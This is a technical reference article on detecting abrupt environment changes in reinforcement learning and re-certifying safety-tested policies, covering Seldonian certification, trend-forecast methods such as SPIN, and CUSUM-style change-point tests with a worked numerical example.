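# Detecting abrupt environment changes and re-certifying a learned policy

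## Certified policies and environments that change in jumps

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to make a sequence of decisions, such as how much current to send to a robot's motors or how much insulin a patient should inject before a meal. Because a bad decision rule can be costly or dangerous, some researchers have built learners that put a new rule into service only after a statistical test has shown, with high confidence, that it is good enough. The test uses past data, so its result may no longer hold if the environment changes abruptly. Responding to such a change means detecting it, handing control to something trustworthy, and testing again.

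### States, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, a rule for the rewards, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run of decisions from start to finish, and its return is the total reward collected. The total is often discounted by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^(t−1), with γ between 0 and 1.

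Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1 by subtracting the lowest possible return and dividing by the width of the possible range. A policy's performance is its mean return over all the episodes it might produce. A learner has to estimate this mean from a finite number of episodes.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), for example, used a detailed simulator of type 1 diabetes in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. Their policy is a calculator that recommends an insulin dose before each meal, an episode is one day, and the return falls as blood sugar moves away from its target.

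### Judging a policy from another policy's data

Importance weighting evaluates a new policy before anyone runs it, using records from the old policy. It reweights the old policy's returns so that their average estimates the return the new policy would have produced.

For example, an episode might consist of a single choice between action A, which always returns 0.4, and action B, which always returns 0.8. The old policy picks A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, so it earns 0.48 on average. A proposed policy reverses the two probabilities and would earn 0.72 on average. The learner can calculate this from data collected under the old policy by multiplying each return by the ratio of the new policy's probability for the chosen action to the old policy's. The ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for A and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for B, so the weighted returns are 0.1 and 3.2. Under the old policy, these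 occur with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so their average is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 3.2 = 0.72, which equals the new policy's average return.

Weighting the returns makes the estimate noisier. In this example the weighted returns have a standard deviation of 1.24, while returns from running the new policy directly would have one of 0.16, so the learner would need about 60 times as many episodes for the same precision. Longer episodes increase the noise, because an episode's weight is the product of the ratios at every step. Ten decisions like this one can give a single episode a weight of 4^10, just over a million.

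The old policy must also give some probability to every action the new policy might take, since reweighting can't recover the results of actions that were never tried. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) points out that when this requirement fails and returns are never negative, the estimate tends to be too low.

### The Seldonian template

The 2019 paper gives the safety-checked learner its general form. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

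Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

D is the data, a(D) is the solution that algorithm a returns when it trains on them, g is a measure of undesirable behaviour that the user chooses, and δ is the highest probability of failure the user will tolerate. When the requirement is a minimum mean return, g is the required level minus the policy's performance, so g is zero or less exactly when the policy meets that level. Only D is random in this formula, so the guarantee describes the training procedure, which over many independent data sets would return an unacceptable policy at most a fraction δ of the time.

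In the version of Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh the procedure runs as follows.

1. The user states a required performance level and a δ. Their experiments set the level at the estimated performance of the policy already in use, and δ at 0.05.
2. The algorithm splits the recorded episodes into a training set with a fifth of them and a test set with the rest.
3. Using the training set alone, it searches for one candidate policy that looks good and also looks likely to pass the coming test.
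4. Using the test set alone, it computes a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance. If the bound reaches the required level, the candidate goes into service. If not, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the existing policy stays.

Step 4 is the safety test. If the lower bound exceeds the required level, it is the policy's certificate. The simplest bound, from Student's t-test, is the average of the n estimates in the test set minus t × s/√n, where s is their standard deviation and t is a constant that depends on δ and n. For example, if 100 held-out episodes average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the bound at δ = 0.05 is about 0.667, which is above a requirement of 0.60.

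The t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed, which is only approximately true. Hoeffding's inequality requires only that returns lie between 0 and 1, but on the same 100 episodes it gives a bound of about 0.578, and the policy fails. Thomas and colleagues use the term "quasi-Seldonian" for algorithms that rely on reasonable but false assumptions, as the t-test does. On a standard simulated task, driving an underpowered car out of a valley, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh found safe improvements from 900 episodes with a bound that made no false assumptions. With an approximate bound and repeated rounds of improvement, as few as 50 episodes were enough. The rate of wrongly approved policies on that task stayed below 0.6 percent, against the 5 percent allowed.

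In the diabetes simulations, a learner without the safety test often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalised it. The Seldonian learner never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the template to language models, replacing g with a learned harmfulness score. In 30 trials with a small model and δ = 0.1, the algorithm never returned an unsafe model. However, every candidate passed the test, so the trials show that the candidates were safe but give little evidence of how well the test catches unsafe ones.

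*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) notes that a learner that always answered "No Solution Found" would satisfy the Seldonian definition. The paper restricts the framework to problems where refusing is acceptable, usually because an existing mechanism can keep making the decisions. That mechanism is the fallback policy, and the justification for using it comes from outside the Seldonian procedure. A Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but, according to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), "cannot regulate an existing solution trained by some third-party algorithm."

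### Why the data are split

Suppose the learner skipped the split, tested two policies on all of its data and returned one that passed. Each test wrongly approves a bad policy with probability at most δ, but the learner can return a bad policy if either test makes this mistake, so its error rate can reach 2δ. A real search compares thousands of policies and keeps the one with the best results, which favours policies that were lucky on those episodes. Testing a single candidate once on held-out data removes the problem, because those episodes weren't used to choose the candidate.

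When the set of options is small and fixed, a learner can instead test all of them on the same data and make each test stricter to compensate, as the learner in the diabetes study did.

Splitting protects only a single run. If a learner runs the procedure k times, the chance that at least one run approves a bad policy can be as high as kδ. (*Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the 2δ printed in the 2015 paper.) At δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 1 after twenty runs and no longer guarantees anything. For a learner that needs a new certificate after every change in its environment, the bound grows with each change.

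### Where the proof needs a fixed environment

The proof behind the certificate shows what a changed environment breaks. Suppose the algorithm deploys a policy whose true performance is below the required level. It deployed the policy because the lower bound was at or above that level, so the bound was higher than the true performance. A valid lower bound makes this error with probability at most δ, so the algorithm deploys a bad policy with probability at most δ.

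Certification depends on the bound being valid. For the t-test, Chittepu and colleagues state that the estimates must be independent, come from the same distribution, and equal the candidate's true performance on average. But the average of the test data reflects performance in the environment that produced it. The proof therefore applies to deployment only if the environment is the same, which no step of the argument checks. Splitting the data does not help, because both parts come from the same past data.

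These methods assume that conditions after deployment match those in the data. Thomas lists as a limitation that the model assumes the process stays the same from one episode to the next. That assumption fails if a robot wears out after the data are collected, or if bacteria become resistant to a drug that worked well in the records. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh warn that their guarantees are only approximate without stationarity, and mention that firms commonly retrain advertising policies every day for this reason. The 2019 paper leaves open whether better bounds could cover future data that differ "slightly" from the training data. Chittepu and colleagues assume that users send the same mix of prompts after deployment as before, but note that users may learn to rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.

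### Jumps, drift and outliers

Some assumption linking past to future is necessary, because if the environment could change in any way at any moment, old data would give no information about the next episode. Piecewise stationarity is the assumption that suits abrupt change. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) defines it for MDPs by dividing the sequence of episodes into segments. Rewards and transition probabilities stay fixed within each segment, and at least one of them changes at the start of each new segment. The first episode of a new segment is called a change-point. The learner does not know in advance how many change-points there will be or when they will occur.

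A collision that damages a robot's arm is a change-point. Every later episode takes place with the damaged arm, so the earlier episodes, however many there are, no longer represent how the robot behaves. Replacing a sensor is also a change-point, even though the robot's surroundings stay the same. The policy acts on the sensor's readings, so a new sensor changes the problem the policy faces. Even a better sensor can lower the return if the policy had adapted to the quirks of the old one.

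Battery wear, by contrast, causes gradual drift. Capacity falls a little with each charge, so today's episode closely resembles yesterday's, and recent data are slightly out of date but still useful. In *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) built SPIN, a version of the Seldonian template for gradual drift that forecasts performance from its past trend. They name physical damage and upgraded sensors as cases where the method does not apply.

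An outlier is a single bad episode that occurs without a change in the environment. For example, a robot slips on a wet patch of floor and gets a very low return, but the next episode comes from the same distribution as all the earlier ones. The right response is to do nothing, whereas after a jump the right response is to stop trusting the old data altogether. The two can look identical at first, and telling them apart requires waiting for more episodes.

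Jumps and drift are harder to separate in practice than in theory, since a battery that wears out gradually may suddenly fail. Gerogiannis and colleagues also cite results from bandit problems, which are decision problems without changing states, where algorithms designed for jumps handled drift well too.

### A worked example

The running example is invented, and its numbers and the calculations on them do not come from any published study. Returns lie between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the user requires a mean return of 0.60. The environment jumps once, after episode 200, so the change-point is episode 201.

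| Policy | Mean return up to episode 200 | Mean return from episode 201 |
|---|---|---|
| Certified policy | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Fallback policy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Retrained policy | not yet trained | 0.70 |

The fallback policy only just meets the requirement, so it would be very hard to certify with a safety test, because a lower confidence bound normally falls below the true mean. It is used as the fallback because it was already trusted. The example also assumes that the jump does not harm it, which is generous for any real controller.

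If the certified policy passed its test on the 100 episodes used earlier, its certificate gives a lower bound of 0.667 on the mean return. The true mean falls to 0.50 between episodes 200 and 201, but the certified bound stays the same. The return on episode 201 doesn't reveal the drop either, because if returns are roughly bell-shaped, about one episode in six had a return of 0.50 or lower even before the jump.

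What follows the jump is a cycle of four steps:

- **Exposure before the alarm.** The certified policy keeps acting and falls short of the requirement by 0.10 per episode on average. Forty such episodes cost 4 units of return against the required level.
- **Alarm.** A detector watching the incoming data declares that a change has occurred. A more sensitive detector shortens the exposure but raises more false alarms.
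- **Fallback.** The old certificate lapses and the fallback policy takes over. The requirement holds again, at a cost of 0.10 per episode compared with what the retrained policy could earn.
- **New certificate.** The learner trains a candidate on episodes from after the jump and tests it on other episodes from after the jump. If the candidate passes, it replaces the fallback policy.

The last two steps conflict. While the fallback policy acts, the new data comes from it, so the learner must either evaluate the retrained policy by importance weighting, which gives noisy estimates, or let that policy act uncertified for a while to measure its performance.

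## Why trend forecasts fail at a jump

When a policy's performance keeps changing, a learner can certify a forecast of its future performance instead of an average over its past. Chandak and colleagues do this in SPIN by fitting a trend to past episodes and extending it. This works only if the trend continues, and a jump in the environment breaks it.

### How SPIN certifies a forecast

SPIN splits its data as other Seldonian learners do, but its safety test is different. The test has four steps.

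1. For each past episode, importance weighting estimates what the candidate would have earned in that episode.
2. Least-squares regression fits a curve to these estimates, with the episode number as its only input, and extends the curve h episodes beyond the last one.
3. The wild bootstrap, which repeats the regression many times after flipping the signs of its errors at random, gives a confidence interval for the forecast.
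4. The same procedure gives an interval for the safe policy already in use. The candidate replaces it only if the candidate's lower bound is above the safe policy's upper bound.

The safe policy also needs a forecast, because drift can change its performance. Each of the two bounds is wrong with probability at most δ/2, so the comparison is wrong with probability at most δ.

The curve is a weighted sum of d fixed functions of the episode number, called a basis. If the basis contains only a constant, the fit is the plain average that an ordinary safety test uses. Adding the episode number itself gives a straight line. SPIN normally uses a Fourier basis, a set of sine and cosine waves that can follow many smooth curves. If φ(i) stands for the values of the basis functions at episode i, the smooth-performance assumption is

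performance in episode i = φ(i)·w + noise, for every i from 1 to k + h,

where k is the latest episode and the noise is independent between episodes and averages zero. The weights w are unknown, but they must be the same for past and future episodes. That is why a fit to the first k episodes can say anything about episode k + h. Even then, the coverage of the interval is only proved to approach 1 − δ as the number of episodes grows.

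A jump violates this assumption. Chandak and colleagues write that with jumps or breaks "the behavior of the proposed method is not ensured to be safe."

SPIN takes its forecasts from Prognosticator, a method Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues introduced in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020). Prognosticator searches for the policy with the best forecast and has no safety test. The paper lists abrupt jumps among the cases the method does not cover and suggests break-point detection as a possible remedy. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues nevertheless describe Prognosticator as a method for abrupt change in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025). In their account, the data fall into periods, and performance may differ between periods. But the forecast still assumes that these differences follow a trend, so it cannot handle an isolated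 jump.

### What the experiments tested

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system in which a user's interest in each product rises and falls in a seasonal cycle. The safe policy was close to the best one for the first episode. They compared SPIN with a learner whose safety test assumes a stationary environment, and with one that forecasts performance but skips the safety test. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each learner deployed a policy worse than the safe one, against a target of 5 percent.

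| Learner | No change | Slow change | Faster | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Safety test that assumes stationarity | 0.0 | 19.8 | 15.3 | 11.9 |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 38.6 |

SPIN failed in about 5 to 7 percent of cases, near its target, while the stationary test failed in 12 to 20 percent. Surprisingly, the stationary test did worst when change was slowest. Chandak and colleagues explain that fast change makes the performance estimates more variable, which widens the confidence intervals, so the test rejects more candidates and the safe policy stays in place. When change is slow, the intervals stay narrow, and the test relies on outdated results to approve policies.

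They also tested SPIN in the diabetes simulator, with a patient whose insulin sensitivity and other traits swing back and forth between two settings. Performance doesn't exactly follow any curve that SPIN can fit, but the failure rate stayed near 5 percent, so SPIN can tolerate some error in the shape of the trend. However, both experiments involved smooth, repeating change, which suits a Fourier basis. Neither included a jump, so we can't infer from the low failure rates how SPIN would handle one.

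### The forecasts in the worked example

Suppose the learner in the running example repeats its safety test after every episode, using all episodes so far. The certified policy earns 0.70 on average for the first 200 episodes and 0.50 afterwards, and the requirement is 0.60.

The figures below are this reference's own calculations. They use the expected return in each episode and one-sided 95 percent bounds, so results from a single run would scatter around them. They also assume that all the data came from running the certified policy, which avoids the extra noise of importance weighting.

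| Episodes since the jump | True mean | Constant fit | Straight line | Fourier fit, two waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

Twenty episodes after the jump, a constant fit gives an average of (200 × 0.70 + 20 × 0.50)/220, or about 0.68, because the old episodes outnumber the new ones ten to one. The lower bound stays above 0.60 for roughly 130 episodes after the jump, so the policy keeps passing the test while earning 0.50. SPIN's comparison is stricter, because the candidate must also beat an upper bound for the fallback policy. Even so, if the fallback had an equally long and clean record, the candidate would pass for about 65 episodes under a constant fit.

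A straight-line forecast reacts much faster, and its lower bound stays above 0.60 for only about 15 episodes. The forecast is a weighted sum of past returns, with the latest return weighted four times as heavily as in a plain average and the oldest third weighted negatively. According to Prognosticator's paper, these negative weights let the forecast favour a policy whose results are improving. However, the forecast's standard error is about twice that of the plain average.

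After a jump, the trend line extends a decline that has already ended. Its forecast falls below the true value of 0.50 after 100 episodes and reaches a low of about 0.43 after 400. When performance has fallen, underestimating it is the safer error, but it could make the learner reject a policy that meets a requirement below 0.50.

In the mirror case, performance rises from 0.50 to 0.70 after episode 200. After another 200 episodes, the line predicts 0.75 with a 95 percent lower bound of about 0.716, above the true value of 0.70. With normally distributed noise, about four runs in five would produce a lower bound above the true mean, instead of the intended one in twenty. More data makes this worse for a while. After 400 episodes in the new environment, the forecast is about 0.77 and the lower bound about 0.74, so the policy would pass a requirement of 0.73 that it doesn't meet.

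A Fourier fit with only a few waves cannot reproduce a sudden jump. The fitted curve spreads the jump over many episodes and ripples on both sides of it. Adding more waves makes the slope steeper and the ripples narrower, but the curve still overshoots right next to the jump, on either side, by about 9 percent of the jump's height.

The way Prognosticator scales time causes a further problem with the forecast. It divides each episode number by the number of the farthest episode it forecasts, so when it forecasts one episode ahead, that episode is at exactly 1. Every wave in the basis completes a whole number of cycles between 0 and 1, so the fitted curve has the same value at both ends. The forecast for the next episode therefore equals the fitted value at the start of the record. There the curve has to join the newest returns, around 0.50, to the oldest, around 0.70, so its value is near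 the midpoint.

With two waves, this fit fails the 0.60 test after about ten episodes, sooner than the straight line does. But its forecast then stays near 0.60, which doesn't match the policy's performance in either environment. Its lower bound is about 0.56 after both 200 and 400 episodes, so a policy earning 0.50 would still pass a requirement of 0.55.

### Other forecasters

Trend forecasts fail at a jump partly because they use old data, and other forecasting methods use less of it. In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of artificial monthly series that were identical except for one sudden level shift of three standard deviations. A method that repeats last year's value for the same month was unaffected unless the shift fell within the last year. A neural network that reads only the latest 18 observations was strongly affected by shifts inside that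 window and hardly at all by earlier ones. Exponential smoothing, though fitted to the whole history, lost only a little accuracy from a shift six or more observations back, because it gives recent observations more weight.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) develops a method that forecasts a policy's next performance from its earlier performances instead of from the episode number. Such a forecast can move to a new level once new episodes arrive. However, the paper reports that importance-weighted estimates from single episodes are so noisy that they predict the next performance only weakly.

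Results from ordinary forecasting also need care because the breaks studied there can be much larger relative to the noise. In the running example, the jump is only one standard deviation of a single return. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) used a break of ten standard deviations of the observation noise. This inflated the estimated variance so much that the classical methods' 80 percent intervals covered 97 percent or more of the outcomes. TimesFM-3, a large pretrained forecasting model from Google, covered 83 to 89 percent with intervals about half as wide. A break that large gives some protection by making the uncertainty obvious. In the running example, the jump raises the estimated standard deviation only from 0.20 to about 0.22 after 130 episodes, which has little effect on the test.

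In all these cases, the break was within the data. Ebrahim and colleagues put it there because a break after the data ends is "unforecastable by any method."

### Two environments with the same past

The limit on forecasting a jump can be proved for any method. Consider two environments, A and B, that are identical up to episode k. At episode k + 1, A stays the same and the policy still earns 0.70, while B jumps and the policy earns 0.50. The policy must earn at least 0.60.

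A test that runs after episode k can use only data from the first k episodes. These data have the same distribution in A and B, so the test approves the policy with the same probability q in both. In B every approval is a mistake, so a guarantee with failure probability δ requires q to be at most δ. The test therefore approves the policy in A with probability at most δ too, even though the policy is good there. At δ = 0.05, a test that is safe in both environments must reject the good policy at least 95 percent of the time.

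The argument holds for any k, so a longer record does not help. Better bounds, a richer basis or a larger forecasting model do not help either, because they all use the same data. *Robust Forecasting* (2020) makes a similar point in econometrics: if the world may change at the moment of the forecast, a set of forecast distributions remains possible even when the model's past parameters are known exactly.

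Solving this problem requires an assumption that rules out B or makes it unlikely. SPIN rules it out by assuming a smooth trend. A weaker assumption limits how often jumps occur. If the chance of a jump before the next episode is at most 1 in 1,000, a certificate that is valid in the current environment fails in the next episode with probability at most δ + 0.001. The learner would need evidence for the 1-in-1,000 limit, such as records of many similar machines.

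Past data can help predict what follows an abrupt change if the change repeats. Shimizu and colleagues estimate a policy's value on a future date by giving weight to past data that share a feature with that date, such as the day of the week or the season. If users behave differently at weekends, data from earlier Saturdays help predict next Saturday, however abrupt the change is on Friday night. The method requires the feature to have appeared in the data before, so it does not apply to a robot's first collision.

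Even when changes repeat, their timing can be hard to predict. Motorway traffic, for example, switches abruptly between free flow at about 65 miles per hour and congestion at 10 to 20. In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three pretrained forecasting models on data from motorway sensors at congested locations. During transitions, intervals meant to contain the true speed 90 percent of the time did so as little as 55 percent of the time.

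In these periods traffic either keeps flowing or collapses, but the models centred their intervals between these outcomes, at speeds that rarely last. The Fourier forecast of 0.60 in the running example makes the same kind of error. Sampling from each sensor's history covered about 82 percent of outcomes, because that history contained many collapses. But it was no better than the models at predicting whether traffic would keep flowing or collapse.

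### Limits on the speed of change

Another way to exclude environment B is to limit how much the environment can change between consecutive episodes. Chandak and colleagues prove that under such a limit a policy's performance changes by at most L × h over h episodes, where

L = γ·R_max·ε_P/(1 − γ)² + ε_R/(1 − γ).

This is a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast a quantity can change. Rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, and γ is the discount factor. For any state and action, between consecutive episodes, ε_P is the most that the next-state probabilities can change, summed over all next states, and ε_R is the most that the expected reward can change.

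The first term grows quickly as γ approaches 1, because a small change in the transitions can affect every later step of an episode. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, ε_P = 0.001 and constant rewards, L is 9.9. Returns can range from −100 to 100, so L is about 0.05 per episode when returns are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The certified policy in the running example exceeds its requirement by 0.10, so under the bound it could lose that margin in about two episodes, even though the transitions have barely changed.

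Chandak and colleagues give an example in which performance changes by exactly the amount the bound allows. The example sets γ to 0, which removes the transition term, so it shows that the reward term can't be tightened but doesn't test the transition term, which causes the trouble. They consider the bound too loose to be useful unless the environment is almost stationary, so they make their assumption directly about performance.

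The limits ε_P and ε_R must hold between every pair of consecutive episodes, so they must be large enough to include a jump. In the running example, performance falls by 0.20 in one episode on a scale from 0 to 1, so L must be at least 0.20. The bound then allows another fall of that size before every future episode, even if the environment never changes again.

In *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025) study a learner that chooses an action in each round before it sees that round's safety constraint. If the constraint's value can change by at most a known amount between rounds, the learner can guarantee no violations by choosing actions that satisfy the previous constraint with that amount to spare. This guarantee depends on seeing the full constraint after each round, whereas a reinforcement learner sees only noisy returns. Hamoud and colleagues also warn that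 without the limit, a large abrupt change "may make safety impossible to guarantee."

In the running example, the same approach would need a margin of 0.20 to cover the jump. The learner would have to require a mean return of 0.80 to guarantee 0.60 in the next episode. The certified policy earns 0.70, so it would have failed that test from the start.

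## Online change-point tests: false alarms against delay

A learner that can't predict a jump can still detect it afterwards, because the returns then come from a different distribution. An online change-point test processes the returns one at a time and, after each one, either raises an alarm or continues.

The simplest test compares each return with a cutoff. Walter Shewhart introduced charts of this kind for factory quality control in the 1920s. In the running example, returns average 0.70 before the jump and 0.50 after it. If they are normally distributed, a cutoff of about 0.08 gives one false alarm per 1,000 episodes on average. After the jump, fewer than 2 percent of returns fall below that cutoff, so the alarm takes about 55 episodes on average. The test is slow because a return of 0.40 counts for nothing, however many of them arrive in a row. (Calculations on the running example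 are again this reference's own, and they assume normal returns unless the text says otherwise.)

### Building CUSUM

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", adds up the evidence from many returns. E. S. Page published it in 1954. It needs the probability density of returns before the change, f0, and the density after it, f1.

The evidence in a single return x is the log-likelihood ratio,

ℓ(x) = log( f1(x) / f0(x) ),

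where log is the natural logarithm. It is positive when the return is more likely in the new regime than in the old one. For two normal distributions with means 0.70 and 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.2, it simplifies to ℓ(x) = 5 × (0.60 − x). A return of 0.50 adds 0.5 to the evidence for a change, and a return of 0.90 subtracts 1.5. The 0.60 in this formula is the midpoint between the two means, and only by coincidence also the required level.

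If the learner knew that the only possible change-point was episode k, it could add up ℓ from episode k onwards. Since it doesn't, CUSUM takes the largest such sum over all possible values of k. This sounds expensive, but every candidate date gains the same amount from a new return, so the best date so far stays the best until its sum falls below zero. At that point it is better to assume that no change has happened yet, which corresponds to a sum of zero. The whole calculation therefore reduces to one line:

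W_n = max(0, W_(n−1) + ℓ(x_n)), starting from W_0 = 0.

The test raises an alarm when W_n reaches a threshold h. The table shows an invented run with h = 3, which is too low for practical use but keeps the run short. W_n is zero before episode 197.

| Episode | Return | ℓ | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 197 | 0.85 | −1.25 | 0 |
| 198 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 199 | 0.72 | −0.60 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 0.80 | −1.00 | 0 |
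| 201 (jump) | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 202 | 0.31 | 1.45 | 1.70 |
| 203 | 0.66 | −0.30 | 1.40 |
| 204 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| 205 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 2.40 |
| 206 | 0.35 | 1.25 | 3.65 (alarm) |

The poor return in episode 198 is an outlier, and the next two ordinary returns bring the sum W back to zero. After the jump, returns stay low and W climbs. W was last at zero after episode 200, so the estimated change-point is episode 201.

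After the jump, W rises by about D per episode, where D is the KL divergence between the two distributions, or the average of ℓ when returns come from f1. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, D is half the square of the shift in mean, measured in standard deviations. Here the shift is one standard deviation, so D = 0.5 and W rises by about 0.5 per episode. Before the jump, ℓ averages −0.5, so W tends to fall back to zero.

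### What the threshold guarantees

If nothing ever changes, CUSUM's average run length is at least e^h, so false alarms occur at a rate of at most e^(−h) per episode. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, derive this by cutting the path of W into cycles, each of which starts at zero and ends when the sum falls below zero or reaches h.

1. Without a change, the ratio f1(x)/f0(x) averages exactly 1, so the product of the ratios within a cycle also has an expected value of 1.
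2. A quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of 1 reaches e^h with probability at most e^(−h). That is the chance that a given cycle ends in a false alarm.
3. On average, then, at least e^h cycles pass before a false alarm, and each lasts at least one episode.

The bound holds for every h, provided the returns are independent and f0 is correct. A wrong guess for f1, the density under the new regime, only delays detection. The bound still holds because the ratio averages 1 whatever density is used for f1.

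W has to climb to h at a rate of D per episode, so the delay is about h/D episodes. Wang and Xie's upper bound adds the average overshoot divided by D, where the overshoot is the amount by which the last step carries the sum past h. The overshoot settles to a constant as h grows, so the relative error of h/D shrinks. The approximation requires both f0 and f1 to be correct.

Setting h = log(ARL) gives these average delays, in episodes:

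| Fall in mean return | D | ARL 1,000 (h = 6.9) | ARL 100,000 (h = 11.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.5 | 14 | 23 |
| 0.10 | 0.125 | 55 | 92 |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds only 9 episodes to the delay for the larger fall, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL. Halving the fall quadruples the delay, because D depends on the square of the shift, but it also reduces the loss in each episode before detection.

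The guarantee is conservative. A standard approximation for CUSUM on normal data puts the true ARL at h = 6.9 at about 6,400. A threshold of about 5.1 would be enough for an ARL of 1,000 and would cut the delay from 14 episodes to about 10, but it would leave no margin for errors in f0, which are likely. If f0 comes from the 100 episodes of the safety test, its mean has a standard error of 0.02. If the certified policy really earns 0.66, two standard errors less than estimated, the true ARL at h = 6.9 drops from 6,400 to about 670, below the 1,000 that the threshold was meant to guarantee.

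The normal distribution is an approximation, since returns can't exceed 1. If returns before the jump follow a beta distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, low returns are more common than the normal distribution predicts. The likelihood ratio then averages about 1.08 instead of 1, so the first step in the proof of the bound fails.

A wrong guess about the size of the jump can be just as troublesome. If the mean falls only to 0.65, ℓ still averages −0.25 afterwards, so W keeps returning to zero and the alarm would take about 400 episodes on average.

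### The worst-case delay problem

Raising the threshold always reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. To compare two tests, we have to fix one quantity and measure the other. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), Page proposed measuring false alarms by the mean time until one occurs, and delay by the mean time to detect a change that is present from the start. But a real change can come at any time, and the delay may depend on when it does.

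Gary Lorden and Moshe Pollak gave the two standard definitions. Both take the worst case over the change-point ν and require an ARL of at least γ:

- **Lorden (1971)** also takes the worst case over the returns observed before ν. The change comes at the moment when those returns have left the test least ready for it.
- **Pollak (1985)** averages over the earlier returns, given that no alarm has occurred before ν.

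According to *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009), Lorden's measure suits a change whose cause responds to the observations, such as an attacker who can see the monitoring data, while Pollak's suits a change with an independent cause, such as a robot's collision. The choice makes no difference for CUSUM. Its worst case is a change that arrives while W is zero, because any positive W is already closer to the alarm threshold. The delay of 14 episodes already assumes that W starts at zero.

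CUSUM is also close to the best that any test can do. As γ grows, every test with an ARL of at least γ has a worst-case delay of at least about log(γ)/D. The proof by Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, divides time into blocks slightly shorter than log(γ)/D. Because false alarms are rare overall, there is at least one block in which a test that is still running has a false-alarm chance of at most the block's length divided by γ. A change from f0 to f1 at the start of that block multiplies the probability of any sequence of returns by its likelihood ratio, so an alarm becomes likely only if the ratio gets close to γ. That takes log(γ) units of evidence, and evidence arrives at a rate of D per episode, so a block this short almost never supplies enough.

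*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) extends the delay formula to dependent data. If the average log-likelihood ratio, calculated from each observation's distribution given the past, converges to a constant after the change, that constant replaces D in the formula.

For Lorden's measure, George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal at every γ. Pollak's measure resisted an exact solution for much longer. Much of the work on it used the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible change-points where CUSUM keeps only the largest:

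R_n = (1 + R_(n−1)) × f1(x_n)/f0(x_n), starting from R_0 = 0.

Raising an alarm when R_n ≥ A guarantees an ARL of at least A. Since a sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term, Shiryaev–Roberts never alarms later than CUSUM at the equivalent threshold, A = e^h. In the table above, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, started from zero at episode 197, passes e^3, or about 20, at episode 204, two episodes before CUSUM alarms. Shiryaev–Roberts also raises more false alarms, although both tests have the same guaranteed minimum ARL.

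Tajer (2026), in *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*, solved Pollak's problem for finite γ. He describes a test by the probability that it is still running after each possible history of observations. For a fixed limit r on the worst-case delay, finding the test with the longest ARL is then a linear optimisation problem, and the best achievable delay is the smallest r at which that ARL reaches γ. The resulting tests resemble Shiryaev–Roberts, but they add a varying amount at each step instead of 1, and their threshold changes over time. In one model with binary observations, Tajer proved that the optimum is strictly better than any Shiryaev–Roberts test with a constant threshold, even one with an adjusted starting value. Xie and colleagues report that the delay of ordinary Shiryaev–Roberts stays within a constant of the optimum however large γ becomes, which limits the possible improvement.

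### Monitoring many streams

A learner may monitor many signals at once, such as the outcomes of each action in each state. Each additional signal is another source of false alarms. With 1,000 signals, the threshold must rise by log(1,000), or about 6.9, to keep the same guarantee against false alarms.

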